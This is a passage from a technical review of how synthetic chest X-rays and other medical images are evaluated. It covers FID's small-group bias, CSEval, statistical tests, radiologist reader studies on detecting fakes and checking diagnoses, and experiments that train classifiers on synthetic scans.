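A single feature is enough to show why. Suppose a generator's images come from exactly the same population as the real ones, and each set has $n$ images. By chance, the two means and the two standard deviations will still differ a little. FID squares the differences, so they can't cancel out, and for a bell-shaped feature the average score is about

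$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}=\frac{3\sigma^2}{n}$$

Dutt and colleagues don't report how many test images there were for each disease. If the 5,034 test images had the same mix as the training set, about 1,670 would be healthy and 43 would have "pleural other". With a standard deviation of 2, a perfect generator would score 0.007 on the healthy group and 0.28 on the "pleural other" group, about 40 times as high.

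The bias gets worse with more features. RadDino produces 768 features per image, but 43 images can differ from their mean in at most 42 independent directions, so the estimated spread in the other 726 is zero. A second group of 43 real patients with the same disease would vary in a different 42 directions, and much of that mismatch would add to the measured distance. The bias comes from estimating means and spreads from too few images, so using a fixed encoder doesn't remove it, although Dutt and colleagues write that a fixed encoder keeps their measurements reliable with both 2,000 and 200,000 images.

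Two patterns in the results fit the small-group explanation. First, the gap between good and bad models nearly disappears for the rarest label, "pleural other". Stable Diffusion 3.5, which barely follows its prompts, scored 89.6 on healthy chests, twice Sana's 44.6, but on "pleural other" it scored 203.6 and Sana scored 199.5. Second, Sana's FID for fractures was 172.3, nearly four times its score for healthy chests, even though a broken rib may change only a tiny part of an X-ray.

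Neither pattern is proof, because all the models may draw "pleural other" equally badly, and patients with fractures may differ from healthy ones in other ways, such as age. The models are probably worse at rare diseases, since they trained on fewer examples, but the published figures can't show how much worse.

Researchers could separate the two effects by calculating the FID between two equal-sized groups of real images, which would give the score expected from a perfect generator. They could also test every disease with the same number of images, or use the kernel inception distance (KID), a related measure whose usual estimate averages zero for a perfect generator at any group size. CheXGenBench's software can calculate KID for each disease, but Dutt and colleagues published only FID scores for individual diseases.

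### CSEval

*CSEval* (Cronshaw, Vilouras and colleagues, 2026) turns a generated X-ray back into text to check whether the image shows the clinical content of its prompt. MAIRA-2, one of the report-writing models in the Seoul study, describes the X-ray, and the software keeps only the sentences in which MAIRA-2 marks where on the image a finding is. The software then calculates the RadGraph F1 score between the prompt and those sentences.

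The team wrote 31 prompts, such as "small left pleural effusion", that varied the severity and location of four findings. They generated ten images from each prompt with a latent diffusion model trained on MIMIC-CXR. A radiologist with four years' experience scored each image 0 if it did not match the prompt, 1 if it showed the right disease with the wrong severity or location, and 2 if it matched strongly.

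| Finding | Images | FID (lower is closer) | Image-text alignment | CSEval | Radiologist (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 30 | 7.42 | 0.814 | 0.528 | 1.70 |
| Pleural effusion | 40 | 6.57 | 0.710 | 0.163 | 1.62 |
| Opacity in the lung | 120 | 4.80 | 0.556 | 0.105 | 0.92 |
| Pneumothorax | 120 | 8.08 | 0.597 | 0.043 | 0.14 |

The generator almost never drew a pneumothorax. The average score of 0.14 for this finding means that at least 85% of the images meant to show it scored zero. Yet the FID for pneumothorax was only slightly worse than for an enlarged heart, which the model drew well. The alignment score for pneumothorax was higher than for lung opacities, which the model drew far more often. Lung opacities had the best FID, even though their images lost about half the available points. Group size may also distort these FIDs, since there were only 30 images for enlarged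 hearts.

CSEval ranked the four findings in the same order as the radiologist, but a random score would do so one time in 24. Comparing the rankings of individual images is more informative. Kendall's tau is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. It was 0.375 between CSEval and the radiologist, and 0.291 between image-text alignment and the radiologist. If no images were tied, CSEval agreed with the radiologist on about 69% of pairs and image-text alignment on about 65%. CSEval did better, but not well enough for a hospital or a developer to trust its score on a particular image.

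The scores also aren't comparable across findings. The radiologist rated effusions almost as highly as enlarged hearts, but the effusions' CSEval scores were less than a third as high. Part of the reason may be that the effusion prompts also specified a side, so the description could differ in more ways. One effusion image scored only 0.29.

CSEval also inherits the weaknesses of its report writer. MAIRA-2 made serious misses on real X-rays in the Seoul study, so a low score can result from a bad image or a bad description, as Cronshaw and colleagues acknowledge. All three models in the chain also learned at least partly from MIMIC-CXR. If the generator draws a chest tube in place of a pneumothorax and the report writer has learned to read the tube as a sign of pneumothorax, CSEval will record a match. The reference ratings came from only one radiologist, who knew which disease each image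 was meant to show.

### Statistical tests of synthetic images

FID has no built-in threshold for deciding whether a score of 54 is close enough. A statistical test provides one by estimating how large a difference chance alone would produce. *Building trust in AI-generated health data* (Healthcare in Europe, November 2026) describes such a test, developed by statisticians at Virginia Tech and three other universities and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). The test is meant for companies that must run clinical trials before the FDA approves a new scanner. Synthetic images could shorten those trials from years to months, but only if a trial that used them would reach the same conclusion as one with patients.

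The PNAS method combines statistics with computational topology, which uses computers to study shape. The team tried it on mammograms, comparing synthetic images with patient data across different radiation doses. They are talking with the FDA about a version for evaluating devices.

*Beyond the Lower-Star Filtration* (2026) uses a related approach to describe chest X-rays by their topology. Software sweeps a brightness threshold through each X-ray and records when separate patches appear and merge, and when holes open and close. It converts each record into a list of numbers and measures the distances between lists. To test whether groups of images differ, it shuffles the group labels 999 times and counts how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. If that happened 12 times, for example, the p-value would be 13/1,000, or 0.013, and chance would be an unlikely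 explanation for the difference.

Shuffling accounts for small group sizes because the shuffled groups are the same size as the original groups. Researchers could do the same with FID by mixing the real and generated images of "pleural other", splitting them at random many times, and counting how often the FID is at least as high as the original. But a test on a small group may miss a real difference, so passing with 43 images is much weaker evidence that the generated images match the real ones than passing with 5,000.

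An image and its mirror image have the same patches and holes, so a topological summary made only of these also cannot detect a pneumothorax on the wrong side of a chest X-ray.

William & Mary's *making medical images make sense* (2025) describes how a team at the university trained a diffusion model on functional MRI scans, which record brain activity, of patients tapping their fingers. The team then compared real and synthetic images using confidence regions that cover the whole brain at once. If they had tested 100,000 points separately at the usual 5% level, about 5,000 would have seemed different by chance. A method like this can indicate where synthetic images differ from real ones on average.

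### From a set of images to a single one

These results all describe sets of images. A good FID, high coverage and a passed test are evidence that a generated population resembles a real one in the features the researchers chose to measure. That may be enough for a trial of a new scanner. But if 20 images in a set of 1,000 show a pneumothorax on the wrong side, the averages barely change, and the FID doesn't show which 20 are wrong. If someone picks one image from the set, for instance to teach a student, the set's score doesn't establish that the anatomy or diagnosis in that image is right.

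Software can check single images if it has a rule to apply. Kahaki (2025) describes a method that looks for unnatural breast outlines in synthetic mammograms and ranks the images by how abnormal they are. Its rankings had correlations of 0.45 and 0.43 with human rankings on two datasets. Software could use similar rules to detect a missing rib or a heart outside the chest in an X-ray, but not to establish whether the image shows the disease in the prompt.

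Zamzmi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that synthetic medical data come with a scorecard listing several properties, including fidelity, usefulness and privacy. Dutt and colleagues designed CheXGenBench partly to supply the numbers for such cards. A card makes it harder to publish a good FID and leave out a poor alignment score. To make the FID interpretable, the card would also have to include the encoder, the number of images for each disease, and the FID between two real image sets of that size.

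## Evidence from radiologists who judged the images

FID and similar scores describe a whole set of images, but a radiologist can judge a single one. In reader studies, radiologists judge images under controlled conditions. Most of these studies test realism, meaning whether an image looks real or synthetic. Fewer test correctness, meaning whether the image shows the disease in its prompt. An image can pass one test and fail the other. An X-ray might show a collapsed lung accurately but look fake because the ribs are too smooth.

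### Can radiologists spot a synthetic X-ray?

The best-known test of realism is a March 2026 study in *Radiology* by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues. They showed 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, to 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. One set had 154 images of various body parts, and GPT-4o, then available in ChatGPT, generated the synthetic half. The other set had 110 chest X-rays, half of them generated by RoentGen.

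The radiologists first rated the quality of the 154 images and diagnosed them without knowing what the study was about. When then asked if they had noticed anything unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said that some images were AI-generated. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope*, a paper on deepfakes that target doctors, misreports this share of radiologists as the share of synthetic images they identified. A radiologist who suspected only one of the 77 synthetic images would have counted towards the 41%, so the share of synthetic images that unsuspecting radiologists notice could be much lower.

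Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they classified 75% of the GPT-4o set correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set, the average was 70%. The study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*, gives 62% to 78% as the 95% confidence interval around that average. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA, reports the same figures as the range of accuracy, which could be mistaken for the lowest and highest individual scores. Individual scores probably varied more widely.

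The radiologists' experience, which ranged from 0 to 40 years, made no difference to their accuracy. Specialists in bones and joints did better than others, perhaps because the GPT-4o images included hands, legs and spines, and the bones in them were often too smooth.

Tordjman and colleagues gave the same task to four chatbots. On the GPT-4o images, GPT-4o scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen set, the four scored between 52% and 89%, and GPT-4o fell to 75.5% (Hall, 2026, *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*). A chatbot may therefore be better at detecting images from its own maker than others.

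*GazeVaLM* (Wong, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 radiologists could tell 30 real chest X-rays from 30 that RoentGen had generated from the same reports. Another radiologist had first removed generated images with gross distortions, but the 16 still classified 80% of the images correctly. They had diagnosed the same 60 images about ten days earlier without knowing that any were synthetic, which may have helped. Six chatbots scored between 50% (DeepSeek 3.2) and 72% (GPT 5.2 Thinking), though newer models have since replaced them and may do better.

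Wong and colleagues also tracked the radiologists' eyes and found that their pupils were larger for real X-rays than for synthetic ones, even during the diagnosis task, when nobody had told them some images were synthetic. The team treats pupil size as a sign of how authentic an image seems. But pupils also shrink when a picture is brighter, so a difference in brightness between RoentGen's images and real ones could produce the same result.

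### Starting from a real X-ray makes a fake harder to spot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, tested two newer general-purpose generators, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview. They took 320 real X-rays, 80 each showing an enlarged heart, pneumothorax, pleural effusion and pneumonia, and wrote a prompt for each from the patient's age, sex and reported findings. Each model then generated one image from the prompt alone and another from the prompt plus a normal X-ray of a different person of the same sex and similar age.

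Four radiologists viewed the 320 real images and 1,280 synthetic ones, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. They correctly identified 45.0% of the synthetic images and 92.4% of the real ones. The detection rate was 56.1% for synthetic images generated from text alone and 34.0% for those generated starting from a real scan.

| Generator | Caught, text only | Caught, with a real X-ray as input |
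|---|---|---|
| gpt-image-2 | 48.7% | 30.2% |
| gemini-3-pro-image-preview | 63.5% | 37.8% |

This is probably because a text-only generator has to invent the ribs, the noise, the patient's posture and the disease, and can get any of them wrong. A model given a normal X-ray starts with most of this already right and only has to add the disease.

The four readers also differed widely. Based on the number of images each one missed, they caught 43%, 30%, 51% and 12% of the image-conditioned fakes, in order from the most experienced reader (20 years) to the least (four years). The reader who caught 12% was not necessarily worse at seeing the signs, since someone who rarely calls any image fake will miss more fakes but also raise fewer false alarms.

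Wang and colleagues then showed each reader the image-conditioned fakes that reader had missed, this time beside the real X-ray of the disease. Readers picked out the fake in 79% of pairs for gpt-image-2 and 84% for the Gemini model. The most experienced reader was right about 98% of the time, and the least experienced only 61% of the time for gpt-image-2, where guessing would give 50%. Most of the images evidently contained signs that they were fake, but readers needed a real X-ray for comparison to notice them, and a radiologist at work does not usually have one.

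In an earlier study, side-by-side comparison didn't help readers tell real chest X-rays from synthetic ones. Schuit, Parra and Besa (2025), in *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays*, showed pairs of real and synthetic images to a radiologist with 13 years' experience and two trainees. The readers declined to choose in about 42% of pairs and were right in only 50.4% of the rest. But the images measured 256 × 256 pixels, while hospital X-rays are usually more than a thousand pixels across. Shrinking an image removes much of the fine noise and bone texture that might reveal a fake.

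### Why the detection rates differ

The 45% in Wang and colleagues' study is the share of fakes that readers caught, whereas the 75% in Tordjman's is the share of all images, real and synthetic, that readers classified correctly. When half the images are synthetic, this accuracy equals the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images accepted as real. Averaging the same two rates for Wang and colleagues' readers gives a figure comparable to Tordjman's 75%.

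| Study | Source of the synthetic images | Readers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tordjman and colleagues | GPT-4o, text only | 17 | 75% |
| Tordjman and colleagues | RoentGen, text only | 17 | 70% |
| Wong and colleagues | RoentGen, text only, worst images removed | 16 | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | gpt-image-2 and Gemini, text only | 4 | 74% |
| Wang and colleagues | gpt-image-2 and Gemini, with a real X-ray as input | 4 | 63% |

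For text-only images, the averages all lie between 70% and 80%, and the newer general-purpose models don't stand out. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* gives a similar figure for images from a retrained Stable Diffusion. Using a real scan as input clearly lowers the average. Wang and colleagues measured a drop from 74% to 63% within one study, with the same readers and the same patients' findings. The 63% is 17 points below the 80% in Wong and colleagues' RoentGen test, but six of those points could come from differences in readers, images or generators.

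The readers in the two main studies also had different thresholds for calling an image fake. Tordjman told Hall that one in five AI-generated X-rays escaped detection. If that refers to the GPT-4o set, the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes but accepted only about 70% of the real images. Wang and colleagues' readers were far more reluctant to call an image fake, labeling 38% of the images synthetic when 80% were. They were right about 55% of the time overall, while calling every image synthetic would have been right 80% of the time. Nobody had told them the proportion, and they may have assumed that most images were real.

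Wang and colleagues also gave their readers the diagnosis and one specific finding for every image, such as the estimated amount of lung collapse. A finding from a real report could make a synthetic image more believable, or expose it if the image didn't show what the text described. Readers recognized 55% of the synthetic pneumothoraces as synthetic, compared with 39% to 45% of the synthetic images for the other three conditions. A reader who knows to look for a thin line at the lung's edge will notice if it is missing, so the pneumothorax results may partly reflect whether the images matched the diagnosis, as well as how real they looked.

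FID gave the opposite ranking. For both models and both methods, the pneumothorax images had the best FID of the four conditions, although radiologists most often recognized them as synthetic. Group size can't explain this because every condition had 80 images. The likelier reason, as CSEval's pneumothorax results suggested, is that the faint pneumothorax line barely affects the features FID compares.

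### What the detection rates mean in a hospital

Detection rates from an experiment can't be applied to a hospital without accounting for how rare fakes are there. If one X-ray in 1,000 is synthetic and radiologists do as well as in Wang and colleagues' study, they will flag 45 of the 100 fakes in 100,000 X-rays. They will also flag 7.6% of the 99,900 real images, which is about 7,592. Only 0.6% of the 7,637 flagged images will be fake.

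In general, if a share $p$ of images is synthetic, and readers catch a share $s$ of the fakes and accept a share $c$ of the real images, the share of flagged images that are fake is

$$\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)(1-c)}$$

In the study, $p$ was 0.8, and 96% of the flagged images were fake. With the same reader skill, that share falls to 0.6% only because $p$ changed.

Training radiologists to catch more fakes would only slightly raise the share of flagged images that are fake. If they caught all 100, the share would still be only 1.3%, because they would wrongly flag just as many real X-rays as before. For half of the flagged images to be fake at the present detection rate, radiologists could wrongly flag at most about one real X-ray in 2,200, instead of one in 13.

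A radiologist's approval is also weak evidence that an image is real. Of the 92,363 images that pass, 55 are fake, so approval lowers the chance of a fake only from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,700.

The figure of one in 1,000 is an assumption, since nobody knows how many synthetic X-rays are in circulation. Radiologists who aren't looking for fakes would also raise fewer false alarms than volunteers who were asked to look for them, and would probably miss more fakes as a result. Wang and colleagues conclude that hospitals should rely on records of where an image came from.

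### Visual signs of a synthetic X-ray

Radiologists in Tordjman's study most often mentioned overly smooth bones with an even outer layer (47% of cases, according to Hall), uniform grain or noise (35%) and slightly unnatural soft tissue (30%). Tordjman describes the images as looking "too perfect" in other ways:

- The two lungs are too symmetrical, and the spine is too straight.
- Blood vessels form an excessively regular pattern.
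- Fractures are clean and consistent, and often break only one side of the bone.

RoentGen's images have other faults. Readers in Schuit and colleagues' study correctly picked out images that were far too dark, as if the X-rays had passed almost straight through the chest. They also spotted images that cut off part of the lungs, blurry side views, and dense white areas that matched no anatomy. The darkness appeared mostly with prompts for a heart that was not enlarged, and the cropping mostly with prompts for lungs without opacity. RoentGen may have learned the cropping from real X-rays in MIMIC-CXR, some of which cut off part of the chest.

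The two trainees in that study marked real X-rays as synthetic because they contained pacemakers, catheters or surgical clips that the trainees did not recognise. Readers also judged a real image to be synthetic because it was badly taken. Treating medical devices or poor image quality as signs of a fake would lead to many such mistakes, since very ill patients have the most tubes and the poorest-quality X-rays.

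Confidence isn't a reliable guide either. In *SurgRFO* (2026), radiologists detected some of the synthetic chest X-rays showing objects left behind after surgery, but their confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. The signs that an image is fake can also go out of date when a company updates its model. Tordjman and colleagues have published their images with quizzes so that doctors can practise, but the fakes come from GPT-4o and will not show doctors the flaws specific to later generators.

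### Does the image show the disease?

Radiologists in Tordjman's study correctly diagnosed about 92% of both the real and the synthetic images, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a news item in the urgent-care journal JUCM. This is a good result for GPT-4o, but it doesn't show that a chatbot can draw a subtle lung disease on request. The images covered many body parts, and a synthetic fracture with an unusually clean line may be easier to diagnose than a real one.

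Schuit and colleagues tested whether 480 images matched their labels for four chest findings. A third of the images were real, a third came from RoentGen, and a third came from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older design in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Half of each group was supposed to show the finding and half was not. Three readers saw each image with its label and rated whether the label was right. The table gives the share of images in which they judged the finding to be present, averaged across readers.

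| Finding | Real, with / without | GAN, with / without | RoentGen, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 48% / 37% | 40% / 21% | 92% / 78% |
| Enlarged heart outline | 85% / 30% | 93% / 20% | 100% / 47% |
| Opacity in the lung | 42% / 7% | 7% / 7% | 27% / 38% |
| Pleural effusion | 70% / 5% | 61% / 2% | 83% / 2% |

A good generator would draw a finding often when the prompt asks for it and rarely when the prompt rules it out. RoentGen did this for pleural effusion, where it did better than the real images. It drew atelectasis almost every time the prompt asked for it, but also in 78% of the images that were meant not to have it. Readers saw lung opacities more often when the prompt ruled them out than when it asked for them, so the prompt had the wrong effect, if any.

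The prompts help to explain this. Schuit and colleagues typed only the name of a finding that should be present, such as "Atelectasis", and put "No" in front of the name if it should be absent. Text encoders give a finding and its negation similar representations, so "No atelectasis" may well have steered RoentGen towards atelectasis. The GAN took a separate yes-or-no setting for each finding instead of text, and it had fewer unwanted findings in every row where RoentGen had many. Effusion may be the exception because radiologists write "no pleural effusion" so often that RoentGen had plenty of chances to learn the phrase. The evidence for this explanation is only suggestive, because there were about 20 images in each half and a single wording for each prompt.

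Readers agreed with the labels of the real images only 71% of the time, compared with 69% for the GAN's images and 67% for RoentGen's. The images were small and the readers couldn't adjust the contrast, which made faint opacities hard to see. These conditions account for part of RoentGen's apparent failure on lung opacity, but they don't account for why the word "no" had so little effect.

Hiding the prompt from the readers gives a cleaner test, because a reader who knows that an image should show an effusion is more likely to see one. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) did this in *RoentMod*, which tests a tool that uses RoentGen to add a disease to a real X-ray. A radiologist and a trainee assessed 800 edited images between them and judged 93% realistic. The requested finding was present in 99% of images for a hernia or a lung mass, 97% for fluid in the lungs (oedema), 93% for pleural effusion,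 92% for an enlarged heart and 89% for pneumonia. The abstract's range of 89% to 99% leaves out emphysema (76%) and lung nodules (70%). The readers disagreed about those, and the team dropped them from the rest of the study.

The edits also added unrequested findings. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, which makes medical sense because a failing heart often causes oedema. But it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for each of the other conditions. Half the images with added lung nodules also showed oedema, which nodules don't cause. Cooke and colleagues report notable unprompted disease in only 4% of images, but that figure excludes the eight conditions they tested. RoentGen probably learned the combinations from the hospital's patients, many of whom were elderly and had several illnesses at once, just as it learned to draw chest tubes along with pneumothoraces.

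Ratings of how well an image matches its report depend heavily on the rater. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) had two radiologists rate how well images from their own model, ChexGen, and from RoentGen matched 150 reports. The radiologists used a scale from −2 (complete mismatch) to 2 (perfect match) and did not know which model had made each image.

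| Model | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| ChexGen | 1.41 | 0.49 |
| RoentGen | 0.73 | −0.14 |

Both radiologists preferred ChexGen to RoentGen, by about 0.7 and 0.6 points, so the ranking is fairly reliable, though both were on the team that built ChexGen. The absolute scores are not reliable, because the two radiologists differed by about 0.9 points on the same images, more than the gap between the models. The first radiologist's scores alone would have suggested that RoentGen mostly follows its reports, and the second's that it mostly doesn't.

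### Scoring anatomy, disease and quality separately

A shared scale with written definitions could reduce such differences. In *Evaluating the clinical plausibility of generative AI-Synthesized imaging*, Bhattacharya, Garcia Camargo and colleagues (2026) ask radiologists to score anatomy out of 4, pathology (the disease itself) out of 4, and image quality out of 2. *GliomaINK* (2026), a paper on brain tumour MRI, uses the same scales and defines the levels. A pathology score of 0 means the expected disease is missing or unrealistic, 1 or 2 means it is present "but implausible or misplaced", and 4 means it looks clinically real.

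Bhattacharya and colleagues tried the method on chest X-rays based on 50 patients and brain MRI based on 20. Their own generators, which receive extra anatomical guidance, scored 3.5 to 3.7 for anatomy, 3.3 to 3.7 for pathology and 1.8 to 2.0 for quality. Standard models such as Stable Diffusion often produced images that looked plausible but got the anatomy or the disease wrong. Because the team was comparing its own generators with rivals, other groups need to confirm the size of the lead.

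Separate scores matter because a total can hide a serious error. A generated X-ray with perfect anatomy and quality that shows a left pneumothorax on the right gets 4 points for anatomy, 2 for quality and 1 or 2 for the misplaced disease, for a total of 7 or 8 out of 10. A slightly blurry image with the pneumothorax on the correct side might score no higher. In *GliomaINK*, one model that predicts contrast-enhanced MRI from T2 scans similarly averaged 3.86 out of 4 for anatomy but only 2.46 for pathology.

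There is little evidence from radiologists on MRI generated from text. One of the few tests is by Kim and colleagues, in which two clinicians tried to name the tumour mutation. *Technically Plausible but Clinically Misleading?* (2026) describes a pilot on synthetic prostate MRI that assessed both whether images were plausible and whether they contained misleading cues. The check for misleading cues is a useful addition, but the pilot had only one reader.

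### What students and radiologists would use it for

Morrison, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *A Human-Centered Approach to Identifying Promises, Risks, & Challenges*, asked eight radiologists, four trainees and two medical students how they would use an image generator. Nine of them tried MedSyn, which generates 3D CT scans of the lungs from text, in interviews of about 45 minutes. Most of the uses participants suggested would apply equally to X-rays.

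The radiologists mentioned teaching most often. One lecturer wanted to type in a list of obscure diseases and come back an hour later to a set of examples for the slides. A trainee said it can take more than 200 cases to see one positive finding, and that generating positive examples would save time. Another generated images of two versions of lung cancer and put them side by side. Trainees on night duty imagined keeping generated examples of the five injuries they most needed to check for when a trauma patient arrived.

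For teaching, realism matters less than correctness. A radiologist with more than 20 years' experience said that a generated scan doesn't have to pass for a real one, as long as a student could use it to recognise the disease on a real CT. But when this radiologist asked the tool for a type of pneumonia, the scan also showed cancer that had spread to the bones. An expert can ignore the cancer, but a student may think it is part of the pneumonia.

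Students may also see the finding they asked for whether or not it is there. A fourth-year student requested an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, and thought it was potentially visible in the result. Doctors normally look for a dissection on CT with injected contrast, and MedSyn had not been trained on such scans. The student later wondered whether they had seen what they wanted to see.

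Some radiologists saw a use for generated scans in their daily work. One trainee described a real patient's effusion as small, generated a scan from that description, and found that the generated effusion was smaller than the patient's. The trainee then considered calling the patient's effusion mild instead. This comparison can help doctors reconsider their wording, but the size the model generates for "small" only reflects an average of how other doctors have used the word. A radiologist also suggested showing generated scans to colleagues as additional evidence for a diagnosis. The scans would not be evidence, because a scan generated from a doctor's diagnosis will agree with it even if the diagnosis is wrong.

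The participants also compared the tool with Radiopaedia, which was already available to them. The tool took about three minutes to generate a scan, and several participants found the scans blurry. Radiopaedia provides real cases immediately, with notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. Several participants said that trainees must still see large numbers of real patients' scans, whatever else they use.

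Morrison and colleagues' interviews cover what people expect but don't test whether anyone learns more. To find out, researchers could teach one group of students with generated scans and another with the same number of real ones, then test both on real scans that neither group had seen.

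## Experiments that train or test diagnostic AI on synthetic images

Researchers have tested many times whether synthetic images improve diagnostic AI. They train one classifier on real scans and another on real and synthetic scans, then test both on scans from real patients. If the second classifier does better, the synthetic images helped, even if some of them contained errors.

The test patients must be absent from the training data of both the generator and the classifier. If the generator trained on the X-ray of a test patient with a small left pneumothorax, it may produce a similar image, which then enters the classifier's training set with the label "pneumothorax". The classifier will probably diagnose that patient correctly, and the researchers will measure an improvement that would not occur in new patients.

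### Why copies of the data could help

A generator that learned only from a hospital's own scans can't add facts about disease that those scans lack. Let $\theta$ stand for the true relation between X-rays and disease, $D$ for the real training data, and $S$ for synthetic images made from $D$ alone. Then

$$I(\theta;\,D,S)=I(\theta;\,D)$$

where $I$ measures how much the data reduce uncertainty about $\theta$. Adding $S$ to $D$ reduces it no further. But this describes an ideal learner, and a real classifier never extracts everything that its training data contain. Synthetic images can make up part of the difference.

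Synthetic images can add examples of diseases that are rare in the training data. Ji and colleagues, who built the ChexGen generator, had 45,000 X-rays to train their classifier, of which only 1,471 showed a pneumothorax. A classifier that never reported one would be wrong on only 3.3% of them. Repeating the 1,471 images makes the disease more common in the training data, but the classifier may then memorise those patients' ribs. A generator can instead draw a pneumothorax in many different chests. Synthetic images can also rebalance groups of patients. In the RoentGen-v2 experiment, Asian patients account for 3.7% of the real training X-rays and 17.3% of the synthetic ones.

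Even if the mix stays the same, extra images make it harder for a classifier to memorise its training data, an effect engineers call regularisation. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2023), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, describe diffusion models as another form of regularisation. In their tests on skin photographs, classifiers trained with synthetic images represented photographs from different clinics more similarly. The distance between the clinics' datasets was 18.6% smaller than with ordinary augmentation, which alters real images by, for example, rotating or recolouring them. The classifiers apparently relied less on the quirks of one clinic. The synthetic images helped even though dermatologists judged only half of a sample of them good enough for a diagnosis.

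A generator can also bring in knowledge from elsewhere, and then the equation no longer applies. Stable Diffusion learned from billions of web images before it was trained on MIMIC-CXR scans. The radiology reports may be another source of knowledge. Most X-ray classifiers learn from about 14 yes-or-no labels per image, while a generator learns from sentences that also give the side, size and certainty of a finding. If the generator draws small and large effusions differently, a classifier trained on its images can learn some of that detail.

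### Pretraining on synthetic X-rays

Moroianu and colleagues ran one of the largest such experiments on chest X-rays, using the 565,154 images they had generated with RoentGen-v2. They trained a standard image classifier on about 66,000 real X-rays, on synthetic X-rays alone, on a mix of both, and on synthetic X-rays followed by real ones. The first three versions started from a network trained on everyday photographs. The fourth started from an untrained network, with the synthetic X-rays replacing the photographs.

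They tested the classifiers on more than 137,000 real X-rays. Some came from MIMIC-CXR, the source of the generator's training images, and the rest from hospitals in California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. The MIMIC-CXR test patients had no images in the training data of either the generator or the classifiers, so these results pass the test for leaks. The table gives AUROC averaged over eight labels.

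| Test set | Real only | Real and synthetic mixed | Synthetic first, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR (home) | 0.772 | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| CheXpert (California) | 0.700 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| NIH (Maryland) | 0.661 | 0.696 | 0.726 |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.721 | 0.753 | 0.781 |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.641 | 0.641 | 0.683 |

Mixing synthetic images with real ones in training did not improve results at the site that supplied the real images, but it did at three of the four external sites. The benefit levelled off at about 300,000 synthetic images, roughly five times the number of real ones. Pretraining on synthetic images improved results at every site. Moroianu and colleagues report the gain as 6.5% relative to the starting score, which is an average absolute rise in AUROC of 0.045. This means the classifier correctly ranked about 45 more of every 1,000 pairs of one diseased and one healthy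 patient.

The paper gives the CheXpert score of the classifier trained only on real images as 0.700, except in one passage, which gives 0.661. The lower figure is almost certainly a copying error, because it is the score for NIH and the confidence interval beside it is also the one for NIH. The classifier trained only on synthetic images scored 0.715 on CheXpert, a gain of 0.015 rather than the 0.054 that the misprint implies. On the internal test set it scored 0.756, below the classifier trained only on real images.

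The order of training probably matters because the generator makes mistakes. In the mixture, about 89% of the images were synthetic, so the classifier kept adjusting to the generator's errors until training ended. With pretraining, the last stage used only real X-rays, which could correct some of the errors the classifier had learned from the synthetic ones.

The experiment shows that pretraining on synthetic X-rays works better than pretraining on everyday photographs, but not that it works better than pretraining on real X-rays from other hospitals, which developers can also get from public datasets. Moroianu and colleagues also found that a classifier pretrained on synthetic images needed fewer than 10,000 real ones to match a classifier trained on all 66,000. But the generator had been trained on the full set, so only a second team that downloads the synthetic images could collect fewer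 real ones.

### Fairness

Moroianu and colleagues also measured underdiagnosis, in which the classifier reports "no finding" for a patient who has one. The underdiagnosis gap is the difference between the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates among patient groups. Pretraining on synthetic images reduced this gap by an average of 19.3% across six comparisons. In MIMIC-CXR, the gap fell from 26 to 21 percentage points between groups defined by sex and race, and from 61 to 52 between groups defined by sex and age.

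Other measures improved less. The difference in AUROC between the best and worst groups by sex and race stayed at 0.149 in the internal test data. In the Spanish data, the difference between age groups grew slightly, from 0.295 to 0.315. Asian women were the only group by sex and race for whom performance did not improve significantly in the internal test. This may be because the test included only 166 of them, or because the race filter had removed many of the prompts for Asian patients.

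The classifiers trained only on synthetic images had the smallest underdiagnosis gaps between age groups, but they were less accurate on internal test data. Finishing training on real X-rays evidently restored the accuracy and some of the imbalance. Because every synthetic image came from the balanced set, the experiment can't separate the effect of balance from the effect of the number of images.

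Ktena and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with a generator that takes disease labels instead of text. They trained it on 201,055 X-rays from CheXpert and tested classifiers for five conditions on CheXpert and on NIH data that the generator had never seen. On the NIH data, average AUROC rose by 5.2% and the gap between the sexes shrank by 44.6%. The gains on CheXpert were smaller. Enlarged heart seems to account for most of the NIH improvement, since its AUROC rose by 21.1% in a classifier trained only on synthetic images. If the 5.2% comes from the same classifier, the other four conditions gained only about 1% on average.

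The two hospitals' patients differ in how often diseases occur together. In CheXpert, about half of the patients with collapsed lung tissue, consolidation (lung filled with fluid or pus) or oedema also have a pleural effusion, while at NIH most of these overlaps are much smaller. A classifier that learned the shortcut of treating an effusion as a sign of the other diseases would do well on CheXpert but badly at NIH.

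### Gains that come from extra real data

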